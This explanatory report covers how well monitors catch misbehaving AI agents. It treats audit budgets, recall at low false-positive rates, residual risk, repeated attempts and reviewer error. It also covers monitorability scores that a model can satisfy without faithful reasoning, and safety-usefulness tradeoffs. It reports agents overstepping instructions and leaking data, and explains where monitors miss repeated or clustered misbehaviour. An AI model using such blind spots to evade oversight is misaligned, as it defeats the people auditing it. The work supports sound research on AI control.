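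OpenAI varied the monitored model in separate experiments. Over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error to solve tasks, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI also trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pre-training compute. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, although using the smaller model has a drawback. OpenAI trained each of these models only once, and one of them was far from the trend.

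Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar pattern with a fixed monitor of 32 billion parameters and two much smaller models in training. Depending on the training data, the average g-mean² peaked 0.06 to 0.17 above its starting point in the first 300 steps. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. The models' test results mostly kept improving, but had no consistent relationship with monitorability. The monitor was several times the size of either model, so this is weak evidence about monitors that are less capable than the models they watch. Monitorability scores were also lower on harder problems, which matters because developers give their most capable agents the hardest work.

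Xiong and colleagues warn that g-mean² can create a "false sense of monitorability". In their experiments, models with higher scores tended to attend more to the prompt and less to their own reasoning when producing an answer. A model could therefore mention the hint in its reasoning and earn a high score even if that reasoning had little to do with its answer. A separate test checked whether altering the end of the reasoning changed the answer. Its results mostly agreed with g-mean² for the larger of the two models, but less consistently for the smaller one.

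*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used g-mean² to test models trained to reason more briefly. Monitorability mostly stayed stable, except under very heavy compression. The models also acknowledged the influences on their answers about as often as before, so the stable score is less likely to have hidden a fall in recall.

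Companies are starting to publish these scores with their models. OpenAI has added results from its full set of evaluations to the system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3, and has released some of the tests so that other developers can report results too. Readers will be able to compare g-mean² across generations of models, but they need recall and the false-positive rate separately to estimate how many alarms a monitor would raise.

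<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: S6 (Monitoring Monitorability) is not used here. The researcher's note reports that the paper was refused as "not to be used" and asks you to confirm its use, and no confirmation was given. Guan et al.'s own stated reasons for g-mean² and their remarks on calibration are therefore missing, and the scaling experiments rest on OpenAI's announcement, which gives directions but no figures. The critical blog post was marked background only, so it is not cited either. -->

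## How much safety does a fixed audit budget buy?

A company that monitors its agents usually starts from the number of transcripts its staff can read, then asks how much misbehaviour they will find and how much they will miss. How much safety this provides depends on the monitor's recall at that workload and on what the company means by safety. A monitor that catches 37% of misbehaving runs will probably catch at least one of five attempts but will almost never catch all five.

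### How many runs a threshold sends to review

A threshold fills the audit budget, b, with correct flags and false alarms. With prevalence p, recall R and false-positive rate F, as before,

$$b = pR + (1-p)F$$

Subtracting F from both sides gives b − F = p(R − F), so the share of runs flagged can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the prevalence. In the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues, where 63% of runs were misbehaving, Qwen3.6-Flash with hints flagged about 537 misbehaving runs and 31 honest ones. Its false-positive rate was 5%, but it flagged 34% of all runs. If only one run in a thousand were misbehaving, the same monitor at the same threshold would flag 5.05% of runs.

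The false-positive rate approximates the audit budget well only when false alarms greatly outnumber correct flags. Low prevalence alone does not guarantee this. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a monitor with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 0.18% of runs, nearly twice its false-positive rate.

Some evaluations apply the budget only to harmless runs. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) test how well monitors detect people misusing agents, and allow each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs. An operator can set the flagging threshold to meet this limit using only the scores of harmless runs, without knowing how common misuse is. Pramod et al. argue that in deployment this limit coincides with a limit on the share of all runs flagged, because misuse is rare and most flags are false alarms.

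However, a threshold does not guarantee a fixed workload. In the AgentDojo test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20%. A team can keep its workload fixed by reviewing a set number of runs each day, starting with the highest scores. Recall then cannot exceed b/p, the share of runs reviewed divided by the share that misbehave, even if the ranking is perfect. If a faulty update caused 20% of runs to misbehave, a team that could review 5% of runs would find at most a quarter of the misbehaving ones.

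Some monitors give their top score to so many harmless runs that no threshold fits the budget. In one test by Pramod and colleagues, the lowest false-positive rate one monitor could reach was 63%. A team could still review some of the tied runs at random. If misuse is rare and the budget covers 10% of all runs, the team could review about 16% of the tied runs and so find at most that share of the misuse.

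Converting a false-positive rate into false alarms per day requires knowing how often the monitor makes a decision. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, does this conversion for systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. One detector produced a score about a twentieth as often as others, so it would raise far fewer false alarms a day at the same false-positive rate.

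AI companies may have to work with much lower false-positive rates than researchers usually test. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations raised alerts that went to human reviewers, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 runs. A false-positive rate of 5%, which both METR and Ben-Levi et al. use, would have produced at least 500,000 false alarms, or more than 3,000 a day.

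### The risk among runs that nobody reviews

Out of N runs, pN are misbehaving, and reviewers never open pN(1 − R) of those. They leave N(1 − b) runs unopened in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives the residual risk, the share of unreviewed runs that are misbehaving:

$$\text{residual risk} = \frac{p(1-R)}{1-b}$$

Suppose the prevalence is 0.1% and the false-positive rate is 1%. In the earlier bell-curve table, recall at that rate falls from 95% to 75%, 37% and 9% as the separation shrinks. The number of misbehaving runs per 10,000 unreviewed runs then rises from 0.5 to 2.5, 6.4 and 9.2.

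A residual risk of 9.2 in 10,000 is only slightly below the 10 in 10,000 that would remain with no monitor. Reviewing runs at random would also leave it at 10, because recall would then equal the budget and the formula would reduce to the prevalence, p. Readers therefore need the prevalence to interpret residual risk. At a fixed budget and prevalence, residual risk is a linear function of recall, so the two numbers are not independent evidence that a monitor works.

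Gulati and Wunder, who prove the formula, also tested how many wrong answers can be found with a small review budget. Three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, solved problems from two collections, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each model then judged whether its own answer was correct. One score was the probability the model gave to "yes", and the other came from a probe that read the model's activations during the same judgement. For each score, they counted the wrong answers among the 5% of answers ranked least reliable.

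The third column below is the budget divided by the share of wrong answers, which is the most that any score could achieve.

| Model and problems | Share of answers that were wrong | Highest possible recall | Recall, judge's score | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
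| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The probe's recall of errors was 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points higher than that of the judge's score, with a median gain of 7.4, and all six 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Some of the small gains reflect the limit on recall. When Llama worked on MATH, the probe raised recall by only 2 percentage points, but nearly every answer it selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of those selected by the judge's score.

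Qwen on GSM8K is the case mentioned earlier, in which reviewers would find fewer errors using the score with the higher AUROC. The judge's AUROC was 0.015 higher than the probe's, but this did not establish a difference, since the 95% interval ran from 0.048 in the judge's favour to 0.017 in the probe's. At 5% review, however, the probe's recall was 9.3 points higher. Reviewers would open 66 answers with either score and find about 43 errors using the probe and 33 using the judge. At 20% review, there was no longer a clear difference between the two scores for Qwen or Gemma on GSM8K.

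The system with the larger gain in recall can have the smaller reduction in residual risk, the share of errors among unreviewed answers. On GSM8K, the probe raised recall more for Gemma (22.5 points) than for Llama (10.7), but it reduced residual risk more for Llama (2.0 points) than for Gemma (1.4) because Llama made about three times as many errors.

These errors are reasoning mistakes, not deliberate misbehaviour, and Gulati and Wunder do not consider an adversary who manipulates the answers or the scores, so the gains may not carry over to an agent that conceals its actions. They did not carry over reliably even between the two sets of problems. When the researchers trained the probe on one set and tested it on the other, the judge's score had the higher AUROC in five of six comparisons, although some technical settings also changed.

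### Catching one attempt or stopping them all

Residual risk treats runs one at a time. A developer may care more about what happens when a model misbehaves repeatedly. Suppose it makes five attempts, and the monitor catches each with probability R, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one catch}) = 1-(1-R)^5 \qquad\qquad P(\text{none gets through}) = R^5$$

The table applies both formulas to the bell-curve recalls, with an extra decimal place because raising a number to the fifth power magnifies rounding errors.

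| Recall at 1% FPR | At least one catch | None gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95.3% | about 100% | 79% |
| 75.0% | 99.9% | 24% |
| 37.2% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 9.2% | 38% | about 0% |

A paper could report either column as "safety". The chance of at least one catch stays almost flat while recall falls to 75%, much as AUROC does, and drops sharply only at the end. The chance that none gets through falls 55 points at the first step, while recall falls only 20. With five attempts, a monitor needs a recall of about 60% for a 99% chance of catching at least one, and 99.8% for a 99% chance that none gets through. With 50 attempts, the required recalls are 9% and 99.98%.

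The chance of at least one catch is the right measure when a single catch lets the developer protect itself against all later attempts, for example by withdrawing the model. Copies of a model share the same weights, so misbehaviour in one run is evidence about the rest. If the model keeps trying until the monitor catches it, an average of (1 − R)/R attempts succeed first, which comes to 0.05, 0.3, 1.7 and 9.8 for the four recalls in the table. These averages assume someone reviews each run before the next starts. If reviewers work a day behind, every attempt made that day gets through.

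When one successful attack could cause serious and irreversible harm, the developer needs to know the chance that no attack gets through. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can take back once an agent has sent it out. A flag has to come in time to prevent such harm, so they also measure whether a monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm.

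In their tests of harmful jobs that users had split into smaller requests, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful runs, but the first flag fell within that window in only 14% to 50% of all harmful runs. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often during preparation that was not yet harmful. An early flag could still prevent the harm, but a reviewer who opened the run at that point might see nothing wrong and let it continue.

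If harm adds up across attempts, the developer can use recall directly. The expected number of successes in five attempts is 5(1 − R), or 0.2, 1.3, 3.1 and 4.5 for the four recalls.

### When the monitor misses the same thing repeatedly

Attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that fails to recognise one kind of misbehaviour will probably fail to recognise it again. If the five attempts were so alike that the monitor caught either all or none of them, the chance of catching at least one and the chance of catching all five would both equal recall. With a recall of 37%, the chance of catching at least one would be 37%, down from 90% if the attempts were independent, and the chance of catching all five would also be 37%, up from 0.7%.

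Partial correlation has smaller effects in the same directions. Suppose half of models misbehave in a way that the monitor catches 74% of the time, and the other half in a way that it never catches. Average recall is still 37%. The chance of catching at least one of five attempts is now 50%, and the chance of catching all five is 11%. Further attempts would not help, because the monitor never catches the second half of the models.

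Recall alone is enough to set limits on the chance of catching at least one of five attempts and the chance of catching all five. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives limits for repeated false alarms that hold under any correlation, and the same reasoning works for catches. If the recall is R, the chance of at least one catch is between R and 5R (or 100%, if that is lower). With a recall of 9%, that is 9% to 46%. The chance of catching all five is between 1 − 5(1 − R) (or zero, if that is negative) and R. With a recall of 95%, that is 76% to 95%.

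The paper's AgentDojo results are weak evidence of such clustering. At the 5% limit, every correct detection came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service, although each monitor made only one or two correct detections. Average recall over many different tasks cannot reveal this kind of blind spot. To detect it, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same task repeatedly and report how often the monitor missed every attempt.

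### Reviewers make mistakes too

All these calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a misbehaving run recognises it. If the reviewer does so only with probability a, the company stops a share aR of misbehaving runs. Suppose a is 80% and reviewers' mistakes are independent. With the best monitor in the table, the chance of catching at least one of five attempts is still 99.9%, but the chance of catching all five falls from 79% to 26%. Even a perfect monitor could not raise the chance of catching all five above 33%, because the reviewer would have to recognise every attempt.

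Reviewers can also mistake honest runs for misbehaving ones. If 10 of 10,000 runs are misbehaving and a monitor has 37% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers will open about four misbehaving runs and 100 honest ones. If they recognise 80% of the misbehaving runs and wrongly report 5% of the honest ones, they will report about three real cases and five false ones. The chance of at least one catch is then less reassuring, because a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model when most of the reports are wrong.

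False alarms are common even in research settings, where misbehaviour is usually plentiful. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were for safe runs. In the example above, the figure is about 96%. The paper proposes identifying likely false alarms by learning from runs already known to be safe, but notes that those runs may not be representative of the safe runs that set off alarms.

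Reviewing more runs may not help if the number of reviewers stays the same. In the bell-curve model with a separation of 2, doubling the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the workload and raises recall from 37% to 48%. But each reviewer then has about half as long to read a run. If the share of misbehaviour they recognise drops from 90% to 70% as a result, the company stops about a third of misbehaving runs either way. This drop is hypothetical, but a company could measure its own by adding known cases of misbehaviour to the review queue.

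### Alarms per step and alarms per task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and many monitors score each one. As with the ten attempts per case in AgentDojo, a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes 40% per task over ten independent steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the formula for n independent steps as 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, where F is the per-step rate. If the steps are not independent, the per-task rate can be anywhere from F to nF.

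| Honest steps in the task | Tasks with a false alarm, independent steps | Possible range | Rate per step that keeps tasks at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% to 25% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% to 50% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% to 100% | 0.3% |

All but the first column assume a 5% rate, per step in the middle two columns and per task in the last.

The right unit depends on what a flag triggers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a probe that detects when an agent is about to leak information, explains that the rate of flags per call (a call is one action by the agent) gives the workload if reviewers check only the flagged call. If a flag halts the agent, the operator needs to know how many runs contain at least one flag. The operator cannot calculate this from the rate per call because flags tend to cluster in the same runs.

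The paper therefore also sets a threshold by run that lets the probe halt at most one in twenty of the runs in which the agent refuses to leak anything. At this threshold, the probe flagged only 0.1% of calls in those runs. It caught 10 of 38 leaking runs by the first leak, far fewer than with the threshold set by call. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also defines false-alarm risk per sequence, as the chance that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

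The choice of unit can reverse the effect of repeated attempts. The five-attempt calculation kept the threshold fixed, so more attempts meant a better chance of at least one catch. If the operator limits false alarms per task, the threshold has to rise with the number of attempts, because each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* recalculated its AgentDojo results for one, three, five and ten attempts per case, with a new threshold each time to hold false alarms to 5% of cases. A monitor that used only the visible transcript detected 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five and 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are small, and the detection rate did not decline steadily at a 10% limit.

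Longer tasks have a similar effect, and more capable agents can take on longer tasks. Suppose a run contains one misbehaving step, the separation between honest and misbehaving steps is 3, and the operator allows false alarms in 5% of honest runs. If steps are independent, the monitor flags the misbehaving step 67% of the time when runs have ten steps and 39% of the time when they have a hundred. Recall per run could therefore fall as agents improve, even if the monitor still judged each step just as well.

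## How much useful work does a fixed level of safety cost?

When a monitor gets worse, its operator can lower the threshold so that the monitor still catches as many misbehaving runs as before, but it will also flag more of the honest runs. The decline then appears as lost usefulness instead of lower recall, and the two follow different curves.

### Holding recall at 80%

In the bell-curve model, where recall is Φ(d − z), the operator keeps it at 80% by setting the threshold z at d − 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The share of honest runs above that threshold is

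$$\text{FPR} = \Phi(0.84 - d)$$

If the operator discards every flagged run, usefulness is 1 − FPR. The next table is an illustration with 10,000 runs, 10 of which misbehave.

| Separation d | False-positive rate | False alarms | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08% | 8 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 154 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 12% | 1,232 | 88% |
| 1 | 44% | 4,367 | 56% |

As d falls from 4 to 3, usefulness drops by only 1.5 percentage points, which few users would notice. But false alarms rise about twentyfold, so the reviewers' total load, including the eight real cases, grows from 16 runs to 162.

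A stricter target brings the losses forward. At 95% recall, usefulness is 99%, 91%, 64% and 26% for the same four separations.

When flagged runs lose all their value, usefulness is the share of honest runs left unflagged, and AUROC equals its average over every recall target from 0 to 100%. This is because the area under the ROC curve is the same whether we average recall over false-positive rates or the unflagged share over recall levels. In the toy example, catching the five misbehaving runs one at a time leaves 100%, 100%, 90%, 80% and 55% of honest runs unflagged, counting the tie as half. These average 85%, which is the AUROC. Usefulness at a fixed recall therefore tends to fall as AUROC does when the capability gap grows, slowly at first and then quickly.

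The pattern changes if some misbehaving runs look exactly honest and the rest are obvious. While the undetectable fraction m is below 20%, the monitor can reach 80% recall with no false alarms. Above that, it has to catch some undetectable runs by flagging honest-looking ones at random, and the false-positive rate it needs is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{m}$$

This gives 33% when m is 30% and 50% when m is 40%. Usefulness stays at 100% and then drops sharply, even if m has been growing steadily. Where the drop starts depends on the operator's recall target, so it is not evidence that the models changed suddenly.

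### What happens to a flagged run

Operators rarely need to discard everything they flag. If a flagged honest run keeps a share v of its value, then

$$\text{usefulness} = 1 - \text{FPR} \times (1 - v)$$

Blocking a run outright makes v zero. If a reviewer has to clear the run first, v depends on how much value the delay destroys and how often reviewers wrongly reject honest work. For example, if a run loses 10% of its value while waiting and reviewers reject 5% of honest runs, v is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Usefulness at a separation of 2 is then 98%, compared with 88% under outright blocking. Letting the run finish and reviewing it afterwards brings v close to 1, but the review may come too late to prevent the harm.

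More false alarms can also reduce v, because reviewers have limited capacity. Suppose they can review 200 of the 10,000 runs, and the operator discards any flagged run they do not reach. At a separation of 3, they can review all 162 flagged runs, and usefulness is 99.8%. At a separation of 2, they can review only 16% of the 1,240 flagged runs, so v averages about 0.14 and usefulness falls to 89%. With enough reviewers, usefulness would have fallen only to 98%, so most of the drop comes from limited review capacity.

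A flag can trigger more computation instead of human review. In one experiment, Gulati and Wunder had a model solve flagged problems again several times and took the majority answer. With k new attempts for each flagged problem, the model makes an average of 1 + k × (share flagged) attempts per problem, so flagging 10% of problems for ten new attempts each doubles the total number of attempts. False alarms waste computation, and the new answer can also replace a correct one with a wrong one.

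Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a response to false alarms that sacrifices less useful work. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier checks its riskier actions before they run. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

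| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 dangerous cases, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

Suppose an honest session includes 100 checked actions and false alarms are independent. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a third of sessions would contain at least one false alarm. If every false alarm ended the session, usefulness would be about 67%. Instead, the classifier tells the agent why it refused the action, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. Anthropic says a false alarm requires a single retry. If a retry takes as much work as one action, usefulness is 99.6%.

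Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An honest session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

Asking users for approval too often can reduce safety as well as usefulness. Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also reports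 that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though those who adopted it may already have been more productive.

### Two readings of a safety-usefulness curve

A safety-usefulness curve plots safety against the amount of useful work kept, with one point for each threshold. If safety means recall and flagged runs lose all their value, the curve is the ROC curve reflected left to right. If the monitored model were more capable, the whole curve would usually move down and to the left.

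A researcher can measure that movement horizontally, as the usefulness lost at a fixed level of safety, or vertically, as the safety lost at a fixed level of usefulness. The table shows both measurements for the bell-curve monitors, in percentage points.

| Fall in separation | Usefulness lost at 80% recall | Recall lost at 99% usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 3 to 2 | 11 | 38 |
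| 2 to 1 | 31 | 28 |
| 1 to 0 | 36 | 8 |

The decline in monitor performance starts slowly and accelerates when measured by usefulness, but more than half of the decline in recall has happened by the time the separation reaches 2. A company that must meet a safety standard would want to measure usefulness, while one whose customers will tolerate only limited interruption would want to measure recall.

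The second reading also depends on how much usefulness is lost per false alarm. If flagged runs keep 90% of their value, an operator can flag 10% of honest runs and still have 99% usefulness. A monitor with a separation of 2 then has a recall of 76%, up from 37% when flagged runs are discarded. That is slightly better than a monitor with a separation of 3 whose operator discards every flagged run. Reducing the usefulness lost per false alarm by a factor of ten can therefore make up for a drop in separation from 3 to 2, provided that reviewers can keep up with the extra flagged runs.

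### Combining safety and usefulness in one figure

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whom to send for a biopsy. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of correct detections. With prevalence p, recall R and false-positive rate F, the result is

$$\text{net benefit} = pR - w(1-p)F$$

where w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one detection. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains how w follows from a decision about a single patient. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit to someone who is ill outweighs the expected harm to someone who is not. A doctor who is undecided at a certain probability of illness has therefore revealed a value for w, which is the odds of illness at that probability. In an example from *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk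 Prediction Modeling*, doctors who are undecided at a 2% risk of death are treating one correct detection as worth 49 false alarms.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical group of men, 10% of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A test finds 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer has a w of 1/9, since nine of the ten are unnecessary. The test's net benefit is then 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero, as does biopsying none. For a doctor willing to do 20 biopsies per cancer, the test's net benefit is 0.035, but that of biopsying every man is 0.053, so this doctor should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

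To apply the method to monitors, suppose again that 10 of 10,000 runs are misbehaving. The next table gives net benefit as the equivalent number of misbehaving runs caught without any false alarms. It compares two operators who discard every run they flag. The first considers a catch worth 100 honest tasks, and the second considers it worth 1,000. In the last column, the first operator chooses the threshold with the highest net benefit instead of requiring 80% recall.

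| Separation d | 80% recall, catch worth 100 tasks | 80% recall, catch worth 1,000 tasks | Best threshold, catch worth 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | −4.3 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | −36 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

At a separation of 2, the first operator would do better with no monitor than with one held at 80% recall, while the second would still get most of the benefit. The middle column also applies to an operator who values a catch at 100 tasks but recovers 90% of the value of flagged work, because losing less per false alarm has the same effect as gaining more per catch.

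Running the monitor has a cost too. Vickers and colleagues subtract a similar term, called test harm, when a medical test is itself expensive or risky. If reading each run costs 2% of the value of a task, the first operator must subtract 2 from every figure. At a separation of 1, the monitor would then be a net loss even at its best threshold.

Net benefit makes it hard to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a perfect classifier does not always score 1, because its score depends on the balance of positive and negative cases. Under the formula above, a perfect monitor scores 0.001 if one run in a thousand is misbehaving and 0.63 at the prevalence in the test by Ben-Levi and colleagues.

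### Disagreement over the weights

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the weighing of harms as typically subjective, and the weights vary between clinicians and between patients. Monitor operators may disagree even more, because they have little experience of the worst outcomes. The users who lose work to false alarms are often not the people a missed attack would harm. A single weight also has to cover every kind of misbehaviour, from deleting a temporary file to leaking customers' data.

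Vickers and colleagues advise researchers to agree on a range of reasonable values, then plot net benefit across it. If a test has the highest net benefit throughout the range, disagreement over the exact value does not matter. Otherwise, the test's benefit is unproven or holds only for people with certain preferences. A monitor with a separation of 2, held at 80% recall, fails this check if reasonable values for a catch range from 100 to 1,000 tasks, because the monitor is worth using only when a catch is worth more than about 154 tasks.

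The same reasoning applies to the two versions of Anthropic's classifier. Using the first stage alone would catch about 10 more of every 100 dangerous actions but block about 8 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone is better only for someone willing to accept about 780 needless retries to stop one more dangerous action. That could be reasonable for protecting a production database, but probably not a temporary file. The difference in misses is only about five of the 52 test cases, so the true number of retries could be quite different.

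Some operators can avoid choosing a weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that when every model must flag the same fixed number of cases, net benefit ranks the models in the same order as recall. They recommend net benefit when each case can be decided separately and the relative costs are known. For costs known only within a range, they derive scores that average the losses over it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a limit on false alarms and a formula with declared benefits and costs, but uses the limit because its experiments did not measure the costs. Setting such a limit still involves a judgement about costs, but the operator does not have to state it as an exchange rate.

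### Choosing a model that is easier to monitor

OpenAI's monitorability experiments suggest that a developer can also reduce false alarms by changing the monitored model, for example to a smaller, equally capable one that reasons for longer. A separate OpenAI study found that larger models have more control over what they write in their reasoning, and that this control falls quickly as models use more computation at inference. OpenAI associates less control with higher monitorability, so the two studies' findings are consistent.

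This option can require more computation. A language model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its size, so a model a quarter as large that writes six times as many tokens uses about 1.5 times as much computation as the larger model. If it writes only three times as many tokens, it uses less.

Suppose the smaller model uses 1.5 times as much computation as the larger one and raises the separation from 2 to 3. At 80% recall, switching to the smaller model avoids about 1,080 false alarms in 10,000 runs but uses extra computation equivalent to 5,000 runs of the larger model. If the operator discards flagged work, the switch is worthwhile when a completed task is worth more than about 4.6 times the cost of the larger model's computation for it. If flagged work keeps 90% of its value, the task has to be worth about 46 times that cost.

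Deploying a less capable model causes a different kind of loss, because some honest tasks fail or come out worse whether or not the monitor flags them. If the weaker model does a share q of the useful work that the stronger one would do unmonitored, then

$$\text{total usefulness} = q \times \left[1 - \text{FPR} \times (1 - v)\right]$$

Reporting only the part in brackets would make the weaker model look better than it is. Suppose the stronger model has a separation of 2, the weaker one has a separation of 3, and the operator requires 80% recall. If the operator discards flagged work, the weaker model is the better choice as long as it does at least 89% as much useful work as the stronger one. If flagged work keeps 90% of its value, that threshold rises to about 99%.

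## Could a steep decline come from noise or test design?

At a low false-positive rate, only a few honest runs determine the threshold. If those runs happen to score higher for one agent than for another, the threshold rises and recall drops, even if the monitor separates both agents' runs equally well. A coarse scoring scale or runs that researchers wrongly count as misbehaving can also produce a false decline. Other flaws in a test can hide a real one.

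### Six runs out of 120

In METR's experiment, about six of 120 honest runs determine each 5% false-positive threshold. If a monitor flags any run that scores at or above the sixth-highest of 120 independent honest scores, its true false-positive rate falls between 1.9% and 9.5% in 95% of such samples.

An error in the false-positive rate becomes a larger error in recall because the ROC curve is steep on its left-hand side. In the bell-curve model, its slope is

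$$\text{slope} = e^{\,dz - d^2/2}$$

where d is the separation and z is the threshold. At a separation of 2, the slope is 3.6 at a 5% false-positive rate and 14 at 1%. The range from 1.9% to 9.5% therefore corresponds to a recall of anywhere from 47% to 75%, when recall at exactly 5% would be 64%.

If two agents both have a separation of 2, and researchers set each threshold from 120 honest runs, threshold error alone will make their recalls differ by at least 20 points about one time in twenty. The standard error of each recall is about 7 points at this separation but half a point at a separation of 4. Results are therefore noisiest in the middle of a decline, where recall is also changing fastest.

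METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the experiment's runs with replacement and recalculating the result. If the threshold stays fixed, the intervals for percent uncaught are at most about 10 percentage points wide. For its published figures, METR resets the threshold for each sample, and the widest intervals grow to about 50 points. The 20-point difference in catch rate between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an average over many monitors. Averaging reduces this error but can't eliminate it, because the monitors read largely the same honest runs, and one odd run can raise several thresholds at once.

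Runs of the same task also tend to get similar scores. The 120 honest runs come from only six main tasks. With 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2 between scores on the same task, they would carry about as much information as 25 independent runs:

$$\frac{120}{1 + (20-1)\times 0.2} = 25$$

METR's bootstrap resamples individual runs and does not account for the choice of side tasks, so even its wide intervals may be too narrow. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which compares eight monitors, avoids part of this problem by resampling whole questions with all their transcripts. It also warns that its intervals do not extend to monitors beyond those eight. Researchers who want to predict how future monitors will perform therefore need results from many models as well as many runs.

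### How many honest runs a threshold needs

With too few honest runs, researchers cannot certify any threshold at all. Suppose they use the highest score among m independent honest runs. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all honest runs exceed. The threshold is too low if all m runs score below t. Each run does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping the chance of this mistake to δ or less requires

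$$(1-\alpha)^m \leq \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies this formula to monitors and credits earlier statistical work on classifiers. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False-positive limit | Minimum number of honest runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
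| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The minimum number of honest runs needed to certify a false-alarm limit is roughly 3 divided by the limit. If METR's 120 runs were independent, they would be enough to certify a 5% limit but not a 1% limit. For a limit of about one alert in 10,000 runs, the upper estimate for OpenAI's internal coding agents, the minimum would be about 30,000 runs. A company with millions of runs has enough if it can establish which ones are honest, but few experiments have nearly that many.

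With the minimum of 59 honest runs, the threshold is still much stricter than intended. It has to be the highest of their scores, which on average only one new honest run in 60 will exceed. Larger samples allow a lower threshold. The next table gives the thresholds that the paper's method allows for a 5% limit. The recalls assume a monitor with bell-curve scores and a separation of 2, and are calculated at the average false-positive rate in the third column.

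| Honest runs | Certified threshold | Average false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 2nd-highest score | 2.0% | 48% |
| 372 | 12th-highest score | 3.2% | 56% |
| Unlimited | Exact 5% point | 5.0% | 64% |

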